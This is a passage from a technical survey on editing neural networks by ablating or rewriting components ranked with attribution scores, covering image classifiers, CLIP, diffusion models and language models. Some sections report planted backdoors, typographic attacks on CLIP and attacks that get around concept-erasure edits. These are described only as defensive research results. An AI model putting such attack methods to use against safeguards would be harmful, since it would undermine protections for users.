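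COAR-Edit uses τ only for ranking. Used as a significance test, τ would give far too many false positives, since a 5% threshold would select about 1,136 of a ResNet-50's 22,720 filters even if none distinguished the two sets. With a single target example, the target variance in the formula is zero, so only the spread over the reference examples limits the score.

The three contrasts can give completely different results. The table shows three invented components, scored on 10 target and 50 reference examples. Each component's scores have the same standard deviation on both sets.

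| Component | Mean, target | Mean, reference | Standard deviation | Difference | Ratio | t statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.25 | 2.9 |
| Q | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 10 | 2.6 |
| R | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 3 | 1.2 |

R has the largest difference, but its scores vary so much that ten target examples may give a misleading average. Q has the highest ratio, but ablating it barely changes anything. P has the highest t statistic because its small difference is very consistent, but ablating it also does the most damage to the reference examples, 0.8 on average. The t statistic measures how reliably the two averages differ, so it can be high even for a component that is essential to both sets.

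One remedy is to penalize components that support general ability. The score becomes μ_T − λ|μ_R|, where a larger λ protects the reference examples more. For positive scores, λ = 1 gives the plain difference. At λ = 2, P drops to −0.6 and R ranks highest with 0.2. At λ = 3, R drops to 0 and Q ranks highest with 0.07.

A stricter remedy is to exclude such components altogether. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes a method that ranks individual weights on two datasets, one of harmful prompts and responses and one of ordinary language tasks. It prunes the weights that are important on the first dataset but not on the second. Both rankings use a version of the gradient-times-weight score. The method keeps the score's sign for the harmful data, because some weights suppress harmful output and pruning them would increase it. It uses absolute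 values for the ordinary tasks, to protect weights that influence the output in either direction.

Excluding components needed for general ability limits what an edit can achieve. The same paper points out that the full mechanism behind harmful responses must also include general language-modelling components. Those stay in the network, so the edit works only if the behaviour also depends on components that are not needed for general ability.

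### How many components to ablate

Shah and colleagues choose the group size, k, using data not used for the ranking. They rank the components once, ablate the top one, then the top two, and so on, and measure each edited network on a validation set. To help the subpopulation on which a classifier did worst, they chose k based on accuracy on that subpopulation. Across their experiments, the groups ranged from 3 filters to 300 weight rows.

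Fresh data matter because the rankings come from very few examples, often ten or twenty target examples and at most fifty reference examples. Some of the 22,720 filters will rank at the top partly by luck and will have less effect on new inputs than their scores suggest. Choosing k on the validation set also fits the edit to that set, so an unbiased estimate of the final effect requires a third set.

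Pochinkov and Schoots suggest two stopping rules that closely match the two conditions in the formal aim. The editor prunes in small steps and stops when accuracy has fallen either by the maximum tolerable amount on the reference data or by the minimum desired amount on the target data. The first rule fixes ε and accepts whatever δ results, and the second does the opposite.

*SIMU* (2025), a method for making language models forget selected information, replaces the fixed count with a threshold. It updates a neuron if the neuron's score exceeds a fraction t, between 0 and 1, of a reference value for its layer. A layer where few neurons score close to the reference value therefore contributes few neurons to the group. The threshold changes how the group is spread across layers, but the group's size still depends on t, which the editor has to tune.

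### One-shot and greedy selection

One-shot selection scores every component in the intact network and takes the top k. Greedy selection takes only the top component, ablates it, rescores the rest in the altered network, and repeats until the group has k components. This requires about k times as many evaluations as one-shot selection.

One-shot and greedy selection can give different groups when components interact. In the both-needed pair from earlier, ablating either component destroys the behaviour. One-shot selection takes both, which wastes a place in the group. Greedy selection takes one and then chooses a component outside the pair, because ablating the other would do no further damage. In the either-suffices pair, both components start with a single effect of zero, so greedy selection does no better than one-shot at first. It can find a backup only after removing the main component,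 so the main component needs some visible effect of its own.

Pochinkov and Schoots mention backups as a reason to prune in steps. On OPT-1.3B, a language model from Meta, they compared removing neurons 2% at a time, with new scores after each step, against removing the same total at once. At smaller totals, the single step was slightly ahead, though by little more than statistical error. At larger totals, its accuracy on code oddly rose as more neurons were removed. They preferred pruning in steps because its results were slightly better overall.

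Researchers who study circuits, the small subnetworks that carry out a task, use "greedy" in a different sense. The scores stay fixed, and the algorithm works backwards from the output, adding the highest-scoring connections that feed into parts it has already selected. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) reports that the resulting circuits behave more like the full model than circuits made by taking the connections with the largest absolute scores, some of which may not lead to the output.

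Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, tested whether a better search would improve these circuits further. They used integer linear programming to find the connected circuit of a given size with the highest total score. The resulting circuits had much higher totals than those from the greedy algorithm but were hardly more faithful. On validation data, the exact search lowered the main *MIB* score in four of six combinations of model and task. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the scores differ from the connections' true importance. Interactions between connections could also explain the result, because adding up fixed scores ignores them. These experiments select circuits to keep, whereas an editor selects components to ablate, but the same weakness applies to any rule that maximises a sum of scores.

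Removing connections with unreliable scores helped more than a more thorough search. Nikankin and colleagues recomputed the scores on ten random resamples of the data. For GPT-2 on the IOI task, 9.1% of the connections had positive scores in some samples and negative scores in others. Keeping only connections with a consistent sign raised the main score in all six combinations. The same filter worsened results in four of the six on a second measure, which rewards matching the intact model rather than performing as well as possible.

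### Finding mathematics heads in Llama 3.1 8B

In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) searched for the attention heads that a model needs for a given capability. Their main case is mathematics in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers. They measured accuracy on GSM8K, a collection of school-level math word problems. The intact model solves 78.5% of them. A head's single effect is the drop in accuracy when only that head's output is set to zero.

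Greedy selection of five heads takes 5 × 1,024 = 5,120 evaluations, where one evaluation means running the model over a set of questions. One-shot selection takes 1,024. Bair and colleagues reduced this to 100 with a form of regression on random ablations:

1. Draw 100 random sets of heads, each containing 2% of the total, or about 20 heads.
2. Ablate each set in turn and record the accuracy on 100 GSM8K questions.
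3. Estimate the effect of every head with a Lasso regression.
4. Select the five heads with the most negative estimates.

The Lasso finds the baseline β₀ and the effects x₁, …, x_N that minimise

(1/2M) · Σᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − Σⱼ Φᵢⱼxⱼ)² + λ · Σⱼ |xⱼ|.

M is the number of evaluations, yᵢ is the accuracy in evaluation i, and Φᵢⱼ is 1 if evaluation i ablates head j and 0 otherwise. The first term is ordinary least squares, as in COAR. The second penalizes the total size of the effects, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. Bair and colleagues set λ to 0.01 and found that larger values could set every effect to zero, so the heads could not be ranked.

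The Lasso penalty makes it possible to use so few runs. COAR used at least 1.8 ablations per component, and this method uses about 0.1. With 1,024 unknown effects and only 100 measurements, infinitely many solutions fit the data perfectly, and the Lasso favours one in which few heads have nonzero effects. It also shrinks those effects towards zero, so the estimates are better suited to ranking heads than to predicting the damage from ablating them.

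#### Balanced sampling

If each head had an independent 2% chance of being ablated in each run, about 13% of the heads, or 136 of them, would never be ablated in 100 runs (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13), and the regression could not estimate their effects. Others would be ablated four or five times by chance. Bair and colleagues therefore balance the sets so that every head is ablated about equally often, which here means about twice. They found this more stable than independent sampling.

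#### Sparsity and additivity

The method relies on two assumptions. The first is sparsity, meaning that only a few heads contribute much to the task. According to the theory of compressed sensing, finding k important heads among N in a sparse, linear problem requires a number of measurements proportional to k·log(N/k). For 5 heads out of 1,024, this is about 27 times a constant. Bair and colleagues use the result as informal motivation, since a neural network is not linear.

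The second assumption is that the effects of ablating heads approximately add up, so the regression treats any interactions between heads as noise. Ablating only 2% of the heads at a time makes this easier to defend, because a given pair would be ablated together in about one run in 2,500. The estimates are therefore effectively noisy leave-one-out scores, which miss backup heads.

#### Results for five heads

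The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, after ablating the five heads each method selected. The last column is the average over four general benchmarks of language understanding and knowledge.

| Method | Evaluations | Drop on GSM8K | Drop on general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5,120 | 55.4 | 1.3 |
| One-shot | 1,024 | 47.9 | 2.4 |
| Lasso, independent sampling | 200 | 39.5 | 1.9 |
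| Lasso, balanced sampling | 100 | 48.4 | 1.1 |

The 48.4 figure comes from a favourable run. Over three random seeds, the balanced method with 100 evaluations produced an average drop of 40.6 points (standard deviation 6.8), which is smaller than the one-shot drop. With 300 evaluations, the average drop rose to 52.4 points.

The evaluation count also leaves out the search for good settings. Bair and colleagues recommend trying 100, 200 and 300 evaluations with 1%, 2% and 5% of the heads ablated, then choosing the combination whose top heads reduce performance most when ablated, measured on the same 100 questions. Running the full grid takes 1,800 evaluations, more than one-shot selection needs. The best settings differed between tasks and models, so a new user can't just copy them. The method saves much computation only if a few trials are enough to find settings that work.

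The selected heads seem to matter for mathematics. Ablating five random heads lowered GSM8K accuracy by 6.0 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5.8. Replacing the selected heads' outputs with their means instead of zeros still lowered accuracy by 36.3 points. Ablating the heads chosen on GSM8K also lowered accuracy on a separate arithmetic test by 60.2 points. However, the selected heads are not sufficient for mathematics. In preliminary experiments, the model performed poorly when they were kept and most of the others were ablated.

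#### Two heads and the rest

All the methods in the table selected head 21 in layer 16 (L16H21) and head 13 in layer 15 (L15H13). Ablating these two heads lowers accuracy by 35 points, which is most of the average drop from ablating five heads. Bair and colleagues cite earlier work on the same model that found L16H21 tends to attend to the first number in an arithmetic expression and L15H13 to the second.

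The published figures suggest that the effects of ablating L15H13 and L16H21 are less than additive. L15H13 ranked first in the run with the 48.4-point drop, and ablating it alone caused a 28.1-point drop. L16H21 ranked first in the one-shot run, so its individual effect was presumably at least as large. The two effects would then sum to about 56 points or more, but ablating both heads together caused a drop of only 35. This pattern is typical of a pair in which both heads are needed, and it makes sense if each head handles one of the two numbers in a calculation. The Lasso could still find both heads, since a ranking needs only approximate additivity.

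Adding the five heads in ranked order gave total drops of 28.1, 30.7, 33.8, 39.6 and 48.4 points. In this run, the fourth and fifth heads added 5.8 and 8.8 points, more than the second and third, partly because L16H21 was wrongly ranked fourth. Bair and colleagues, by contrast, describe diminishing returns from ablating more heads and estimate that fewer than five usually matter for a task.

Greedy and one-shot selection chose three of the same heads. Greedy selection also chose L18H18 and L18H31, which were not in the one-shot top five, and ablating its group did 7.5 points more damage. The two heads may have become more important after the first ablations, as backup heads do, or the difference could be measurement noise.

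The methods agree little beyond the two main heads. Bair and colleagues measured agreement by recall, the share of the one-shot ranking's top heads that the Lasso also ranked at the top.

| Evaluations | Recall, top 2 | Recall, top 5 | Recall, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 200 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| 300 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.27 |

They explain that the other heads have small effects, so their order is unstable. The small test set makes this worse. An accuracy of 78.5% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 4 points, although using the same questions in every run cancels some of that error. Being in the top five is therefore weak evidence that a head does mathematics, even when ablating the whole group has a large effect.

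#### Heads that many tasks need

The selection uses no reference examples, yet most of the heads it returns are fairly specific to the task. Bair and colleagues noticed that the exceptions kept appearing for different tasks, and call them universal heads. Llama 3.1 8B has three, all in the first two layers. Ablating one of them, L1H29, lowers GSM8K accuracy by 77.3 points, almost to zero, a far larger drop than from ablating any of the groups of five. It also lowers the score on the general benchmarks by 37.9 points. The ablated model often repeats one sentence of its reasoning on GSM8K, and it answers programming questions with the same function for testing prime numbers, whatever the question.

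A ranking by GSM8K accuracy alone would put this head first, so Bair and colleagues filter out universal heads before choosing the top five. These heads also break the additivity assumption. Ablating either L1H29 or L1H31 alone lowers accuracy by about 77 points. The two effects sum to 154.5 points, but accuracy can fall by only 78.5 points before it reaches zero. Any random set that includes one of them therefore gives very little information about the other heads in it.

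A penalty based on general benchmarks would catch L1H29 but might miss other heads. In Qwen 2.5 14B, ablating the universal head L0H27 lowers the score by 44.5 points on programming and 19.7 on mathematics, but by only 1.9 on the general benchmarks. Ablating the five heads selected for programming lowers the general score slightly more, by 2.2 points. An editor has to compare results across several specific capabilities to recognise a head like L0H27.

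#### Other models and capabilities

Bair and colleagues repeated the search in six models and for three more capabilities: programming, producing swear words on request, and rhyming. The table shows the average drop in points after ablating five heads, with the standard deviation over three seeds.

| Model | Mathematics | Programming | Swearing | Rhyming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.6 ± 6.8 | 11.7 ± 3.8 | 80.0 ± 6.0 | 18.3 ± 4.5 |
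| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.8 ± 6.5 | 10.4 ± 5.9 | 36.0 ± 16.0 | 20.1 ± 16.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 22.8 ± 6.9 | 6.9 ± 1.1 | 73.0 ± 25.0 | 32.7 ± 7.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 23.3 ± 4.7 | 36.0 ± 0.0 | 32.6 ± 30.2 | 30.1 ± 10.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.5 ± 4.4 | 34.9 ± 4.1 | 61.2 ± 29.7 | 27.7 ± 10.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 31.7 ± 9.2 | 49.0 ± 4.3 | 21.8 ± 7.2 | 17.4 ± 1.3 |

Scores on the general benchmarks fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The results for swearing varied widely between seeds, probably in part because the test has only 12 prompts, half of which were also used to find the heads.

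The mathematics results give little support to Bair and colleagues' conclusion that larger models concentrate their capabilities in fewer heads. The Qwen figures rise and then fall with size. The smaller Llama models started with less accuracy but lost a larger share of it. The 1B model lost 69%, the 3B model 62% and the 8B model 52%.

Hazardous knowledge was harder to localise. On WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark covering biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, ablating the five selected heads in Llama 3.1 8B lowered accuracy by at most 3.2 points in any subject. In Llama 3.2 3B, ablating a single head, L0H14, lowered WMDP accuracy by between 15 and 41 points. It also lowered accuracy by 36.7 points on MMLU, a general knowledge test with the same format, but had little effect on most other tasks. Bair and colleagues infer that the head supports answering multiple-choice knowledge questions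 in general. Someone editing the model with reference examples that were all in another format could easily have mistaken it for a head that holds hazardous knowledge.

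## Edits to image models

Shah and colleagues tested COAR-Edit on six edits to image classifiers, none of which needed retraining. The method ranks components by how much their attribution scores differ between target and reference examples.

| Goal | Model | Components ablated | Accuracy on the target | Cost elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct one ImageNet error | ResNet-50 | 3 of 22,720 | Wrong to right | Average margin unchanged |
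| Forget the class "chain-link fence" | ResNet-50 | 8 of 22,720 | 66% to 20% | None in overall accuracy |
| Help the worst group in Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 210 of 22,720 | 64% to 83% | None in overall accuracy |
| Help the worst group in CelebA | ResNet-50 | 26 of 22,720 | 47% to 85% | 5 points of test accuracy |
| Disable a planted backdoor | ResNet-18 | 25 of 2,306 | 37% to 84% | At most 1 point |
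| Resist misleading text in images | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 300 of 82,944 | 51% to 89% | None on images without added text |

### Single errors, whole classes and shortcuts

ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. The first edit changed a network's answer for one photograph from "keyboard" to "ballpoint pen". The average margin on other images stayed the same, but individual margins changed. The images whose margins changed most, in either direction, also showed pen-like objects.

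Shah and colleagues then corrected every misclassified image in the ImageNet validation set, using a separate edit for each. The median drop in accuracy was at most 0.2%. A 0.2% drop is equivalent to 100 of the set's 50,000 images, so an edit that corrects one error can introduce many more.

Forgetting a class is a better use of the method, because one edit changes the model's predictions for many images. Ten fence images and 50 reference images were enough to choose the eight filters. The edit also lowered accuracy on fences in ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings, without changing the average accuracy over all classes in that set. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with folding chairs, military uniforms and revolvers, ablating 15 filters for each.

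The Waterbirds, CelebA and backdoor edits deal with shortcuts, which are features that go with the right label in the training data but not in general. A classifier trained on Waterbirds relies partly on the background, so it does worst on waterbirds photographed on land. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, accuracy was lowest for blond men. The CelebA edit raised average accuracy, with each group counted equally, from 84% to 90%. Test accuracy fell by 5 points because that measure gives more weight to the larger groups.

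A backdoor is a shortcut that an attacker plants in the training data. Shah and colleagues put a small blue square on half of the airplane images in the training set. The trained network scored 89% on ordinary test images but only 37% when the same images carried the square. They compared ten images with and without the square to find the filters responsible. Ablating 25 filters recovered 47 of the 52 lost percentage points.

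### Shapley values for finding and repairing filters

Ghorbani and Zou ran similar experiments in 2020 using Shapley values, which average the damage from removing a filter over all possible removal orders. Ablating the 10 highest-valued of Inception-v3's 17,216 filters cut its ImageNet accuracy from 74% to 38%. Ablating 20 cut it to 8%, and ablating 30 reduced it to chance. Ablating 20 random filters did not change accuracy. High-valued filters are more common in the early layers, so some of this difference may come from the layer rather than the particular filter. Random filters from the same layers would have been a stricter comparison.

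They also looked for filters that matter to one class. They scored filters by their effect on accuracy for that class, and excluded the 20% of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy. For the class "carousel", ablating 10 filters chosen by Shapley value reduced class accuracy to 20%, and ablating 20 reduced it to 8%. Ablating the same numbers of filters chosen by conductance left it at 64% and 40%. The Shapley edits left overall accuracy intact.

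The same scores can identify filters that make a network worse. Ghorbani and Zou trained SqueezeNet to classify faces by gender on CelebA, then measured its accuracy on PPB, a set of faces balanced by gender and race. They computed the filters' Shapley values on half of PPB, ablated those with the most negative values, and tested on the other half. Accuracy on Black women rose from 54.7% to 81.9%, and the PPB average rose from 84.9% to 91.7%. Accuracy on CelebA fell slightly. Ablating 105 filters chosen by conductance, many more than the Shapley edit needed, raised the PPB average only to 88.7%.

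A third experiment concerned adversarial attacks, which change an image imperceptibly to force a wrong answer. Ghorbani and Zou scored each filter by its contribution to the attack's success minus its contribution to accuracy on clean images. Ablating the top 16 filters cut the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1%, while clean accuracy fell from 74% to 67%. The edited network was still vulnerable to a new attack designed with knowledge of which filters had been ablated, but attacks built on other networks, without access to this one, became 37% less successful on average.

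### Useful rankings, untested sizes

These edits show that the scores ranked components well enough to find effective groups, and that any backup components left in the network did not restore the old behaviour. They don't show that the scores predicted the size of a group's effect, since none of the edits depended on that prediction. Shah and colleagues set the group size on validation data, so they would have ablated more components if the scores had predicted twice the true effect.

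Accuracy can also hide errors in the predicted size of an ablation's effect. Suppose every image of a class has a margin of 2. Lowering the margin by either 3 or 9 reduces accuracy on that class to zero, so accuracy cannot be used to tell whether a predicted drop of 3 or 9 was right.

The predicted size of an edit's effect will probably be wrong even if the chosen components don't interact, because a component's score depends on how many other components are turned off. COAR fits its scores for a ResNet-50 with a twentieth of the filters turned off, but the fence edit turned off only eight filters.

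Adding up the Shapley values of ten top filters could greatly underestimate the effect of ablating them in the intact network. Ghorbani and Zou found that Inception-v3 stops working once about 10% of its filters are removed at random. In roughly nine removal orders out of ten, the network has therefore already failed before a given filter is removed, and removing it does almost no further damage. Its Shapley value is then only about a tenth of the average damage its removal does while the network still works. The same factor applies to every filter, so the ranking doesn't change.

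Testing additivity directly would take little compute for groups this small. For the eight fence filters, it would mean comparing the margin across eight single ablations, one joint ablation and a run of the intact network. Neither study reports this comparison for the groups it edited.

### Making CLIP ignore text

CLIP is a model that matches images with written descriptions, so it can classify a picture by comparing it with the names of the possible classes. Because it also reads text inside images, an attacker can mislead it by adding a word, such as "taxi", to a photograph of something else. Shah and colleagues chose the 300 weight rows to edit using artificial text pasted into images. But the edit also worked on photographs with real written labels, raising accuracy from 54% to 86%.

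In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) approached the same problem through attention heads. CLIP's image encoder divides a picture into patches and collects information about the whole picture in a class token. For each head, they measured what share of the class token's attention to the patches falls on patches containing text. They then used these measurements to build the group of heads.

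1. Take the head with the highest remaining score and ablate it together with the heads already chosen.
2. Skip the head if accuracy on images with misleading text does not improve.
3. Otherwise keep it, unless accuracy on ordinary images is now at least 1 point below the original model's. In that case, stop.
4. Also stop after ten skips in a row.

The ablation zeroes only what a head writes to the class token. The resulting groups contained at most 10.1% of the heads. On ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 classes, accuracy rose by up to 22 points on images with added text and fell by less than 1 point on ordinary images. This drop was sometimes larger on data not used in the selection, and one model lost 1.74 points on a set of aircraft photographs.

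Hufe and colleagues measure the joint effect at every step, so their method does not need the heads' effects to be additive. Like greedy selection, it can still miss a pair of heads when either one alone is enough to produce the behavior, because it skips each head in turn and never goes back to test both together.

*Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes a head that this procedure might skip. In 62% of clinical chest X-rays, the head directs 34.6% of its attention to annotation marks. Yet the effect of ablating it alone did not differ measurably between images with and without such marks. The paper attributes this to information being spread over several heads. That is plausible, but the result would be the same if later layers did not use the information this head takes from the marks. Ablating it together with other candidate heads could help distinguish the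 two explanations.

In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) shift the attention of selected heads away from the image patches and towards the class token, a milder change than permanent ablation. This improved accuracy by up to 46.9% across five versions of CLIP and four sets of images with misleading text, and reduced accuracy on general images by up to 1%.

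A fixed edit of this kind also affects images that contain no text. Liu and colleagues therefore added a version that intervenes only when a head is unusually active. They measure the size φ of the head's contribution to the class token and compare it with its mean μ and standard deviation σ on text-free images. The head is suppressed only if

(φ − μ) / σ > θ,

where θ is a chosen threshold. This version kept the protection at almost no cost in accuracy on ordinary images. The group of heads suppressed can now differ from image to image, so no single joint effect describes the edit.

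### Rewriting a layer instead of ablating parts of it

Shah and colleagues wrote that ablation is probably not the best way to edit a model. They said they wanted to test whether the scores were useful and whether large models could be edited without gradients. They suggested combining the scores with fine-tuning, which means training the network a little further on selected examples.

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, use attribution to choose a layer and then rewrite its weights. Their method needs a corrupted image, for example one with a backdoor trigger, and a clean version of the same image. Let k\* be the layer's input for the corrupted image and v\* its output for the clean one. The edit changes the weight matrix W so that k\* produces approximately v\*:

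W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ.

Here Λ is a vector found by optimisation, and C summarises the inputs that the layer normally receives. For any other input k, the output changes by Λ multiplied by the number k\*ᵀC⁻¹k, so the output stays almost the same when this number is near zero. Ablating a filter, by contrast, removes its response to every input.

To choose the layer, Yang and colleagues compute integrated gradients along the path from the corrupted image to the clean one and keep the part that lies in the direction of the possible edit. They edit the layer with the largest score, then recompute the scores and choose again. The table compares methods on a backdoored ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

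| Method | Clean images used | Overall accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 93.67% | 99.94% |
| Fine-tuning | 20 | 91.58% | 13.22% |
| Pruning neurons | 20 | 89.70% | 12.19% |
| Rewriting layers | 1 | 93.65% | 1.34% |
| Rewriting layers | 20 | 93.61% | 0.26% |

The comparison used a pruning method other than COAR-Edit, so the table doesn't show how rewriting compares with a well-chosen ablation. Yang and colleagues also tested a skin-lesion classifier that had learned to treat coloured patches as a sign of a benign lesion. Its accuracy was 87.5% on images with patches and 61.5% on those without. After the edit, the figures were 62.5% and 61.0%, which means the classifier had largely stopped using the patches that had inflated its accuracy.

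The advantage of rewriting is less clear on Waterbirds. The supplement to *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* reports that rewriting raised a ResNet-34's worst-group accuracy from 62.90% to 69.18% and left overall accuracy almost unchanged. COAR-Edit raised worst-group accuracy by 19 percentage points from a similar baseline, but in a larger network and with a different selection procedure.

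In the supplement, Yang and colleagues also tested the layer ranking directly by editing each candidate layer separately and recording which edit worked best. The top-ranked layer was the best one in four of five ResNet-18 models, four of five ResNet-34 models and one of two EfficientNet-B4 models. The ranking is promising, but these samples are small, so trying the top few layers is worthwhile when resources allow.

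### Erasing concepts from image generators

Diffusion models generate images by starting with random noise and removing it in many small steps, guided by a text prompt. COAR would be very slow for these models, since it would have to run this process for each of its many thousands of ablations. *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models* (Nguyen, Phan and Doan, 2024) instead uses gradient times change, with individual weights as the components. The output being scored, J, measures how much a prompt that mentions a concept changes the model's prediction of the noise. Ablating weights with high positive scores should make the model behave as if the prompt did not mention the concept.

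Nguyen and colleagues erased ten kinds of object, one at a time, from Stable Diffusion 1.4 by zeroing 0.1% of the model's components. They then used a separate classifier to check whether the generated images matched the prompt. The comparison below averages their results over the ten objects.

| Method | Erased object recognised | Other objects recognised |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 78.2% | 78.2% |
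| Ablation by gradient score | 1.8% | 71.2% |
| ConceptPrune, another pruning method | 13.3% | 66.0% |
| ESD, fine-tuning | 0.7% | 51.2% |
| UCE, rewriting weights | 3.3% | 78.9% |
| RECE, rewriting weights | 0.1% | 77.8% |

Ablation by gradient score did better than the other pruning method and damaged other objects far less than fine-tuning did. But RECE erased the objects more completely and did almost no damage elsewhere. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm may not be the best editing method and that some of the ablated weights are probably involved in several concepts.

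The results also depend on which layers are ablated. The 71.2% comes from ablating weights in the feed-forward layers, which correspond to the MLPs of a language model. Ablating weights in the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt enters, left the erased object recognisable in 25.4% of images and reduced the figure for other objects to 42.3%. Yet UCE and RECE edit cross-attention layers and leave other objects nearly intact. When many concepts share a part of the network, rewriting its weights may therefore work better than ablating them.

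Across images generated from 4,702 prompts, the same method reduced the number of nude body parts detected from 798 to 43. As with Ghorbani and Zou's adversarial repair, an attacker with access to the edited model could often get around the edit. Two such attacks produced nudity in 68% and 69% of attempts.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether the scores predict joint effects. They ablated 1,000 small random sets of weights and found a good correlation between the summed scores and the actual changes in J. This supports summing scores for random sets, but the sets chosen for erasure are not random. Correlation also ignores scale, so it would be just as high if every prediction were twice the true change.

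Another of their experiments suggests that the size of an edit's effect is hard to predict. Some weights have negative scores, and ablating them makes a concept more likely to appear, so enlarging them should suppress it. According to the gradient score, multiplying these weights by 1.5 should change J half as much as multiplying them by 2. But multiplying by 1.5 left recognition of the target object at 78.3%, the same as without an edit, while multiplying by 2 reduced it to 3.5%. Multiplying by 3 reduced it to 0.2% but also reduced recognition of other objects to 35.8%. An editor therefore could not have used the scores to choose the right multiplier. These results do not disprove the prediction for J, because recognition can change abruptly even when J changes smoothly.

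## Edits to language models

Edits to language models range from erasing a single fact to removing a whole skill, such as writing code. Most of them zero or rescale MLP neurons, and they differ mainly in how those neurons are chosen. Attribution scores often identify neurons that affect the behaviour, but they are less reliable for predicting how much an edit will change it, and sometimes even in which direction.

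### Single facts

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), Dai, Dong and colleagues looked for small sets of MLP neurons that each express one fact. They gave BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". They scored each neuron by applying integrated gradients to the probability of the right answer as that neuron's activation rises from zero and the others stay the same. The score therefore estimates the effect of changing that neuron alone.

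Some neurons respond to the wording of a prompt and have nothing to do with the fact. To filter these out, Dai and colleagues wrote several prompts for each fact and selected neurons in two steps:

1. For each prompt, keep the neurons that score above a fifth of the highest score.
2. Keep only the neurons that pass this test on at least 70% of the prompts. Raise or lower the 70% until each fact has two to five neurons on average.

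This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, out of 36,864. Two facts about different relations, such as a capital and a birthplace, shared an average of 0.09 neurons. Ranking neurons by activation gave groups of about the same size, but such pairs shared an average of 1.92 neurons.

Zeroing a fact's neurons lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Zeroing neurons chosen by activation instead lowered the probability by only 1.5%.

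These neurons clearly affect the fact, but a 29% relative drop is often too small to change the answer. If the right answer has a probability of 0.60 and the runner-up has 0.20, the edit lowers the right answer's probability to 0.43, and the model still answers correctly. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that editing the neurons shifted probabilities but had only a limited effect on which answer came first.

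Niu and colleagues also doubted that the neurons store knowledge. They applied the same method to grammar, using sentences in which BERT had to choose between "that" and "those" before a noun. They found one neuron for singular determiners and another for plural ones. Grammatical number was therefore as easy to localise as a fact. They concluded that MLP neurons hold patterns of word use, which can look like facts when the test is a single fill-in-the-blank sentence.

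ROME, a method that changes a fact by rewriting the weights of an MLP layer, showed similar limits. After an edit that makes Rome the capital of Canada, a model should also complete "Rome is the capital of" with "Canada". ROME failed this kind of test, and also failed when the test replaced words with synonyms.

Later work on editing facts has moved away from editing the model's own neurons. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few patterns, called features, which can each involve many neurons. Editing features erased private facts more reliably than editing neurons and did less damage to the model's performance on other text.

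*Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation* (2025) describes adding a neuron to the model and generating its weights so that the model produces the new fact. One neuron was enough for the vast majority of edits. A new neuron can override a fact wherever the model stores it, so this result doesn't support the idea that each fact is stored in a handful of neurons.

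### Skills and toxic text

Removing a skill usually takes a much larger group. Pochinkov and Schoots, whose ratio score compares a neuron's activity on code with its activity on general text, removed 2% of the MLP neurons at a time from several models. In OPT-6.7B, accuracy on code had fallen by about 35% when accuracy on general text had fallen by 5%, and by 80% when accuracy on general text had fallen by 20%. Each 1% lost on general text came with a 7% drop on code at first, but only a 3% drop between these two points. The neurons at the top of the ranking were therefore the most specific to code, and the later ones were increasingly used for both kinds of text.

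The effect of an edit also depends on the kind of neuron edited. The table shows the largest gap, in percentage points, between the drop in accuracy on code and the drop on general text for each edit. An attention neuron here is one number in an attention head's output.

| Model | MLP neurons | Attention neurons |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 59.6 | 28.4 |
| Galactica-1.3B | 52.4 | 41.7 |
| RoBERTa-355M | 58.3 | 41.5 |
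| Pythia-1.4B | 46.2 | 46.6 |

Pythia is the exception, and it is also the only one of the four models trained without dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Pochinkov and Schoots suggest that dropout makes neurons more specialised, though they note that this is surprising because one would expect dropout to encourage backups. The four models also differ in several other ways, so comparing them can't establish whether dropout has this effect.

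They used the same score to reduce toxic output and compared the result with published figures for a fine-tuning method. That method trains a copy of the model on toxic text, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model.

| Model and edit | Toxic outputs, before and after | Perplexity, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, fine-tuning | 4.8% to 0.8% | 16.4 to 16.9 |
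| GPT-2 Large, pruning 6.5% of attention neurons | 3.5% to 0.3% | 18.0 to 18.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, pruning 0.5% of MLP and 0.5% of attention neurons | 1.5% to 0.0% | 7.90 to 7.94 |

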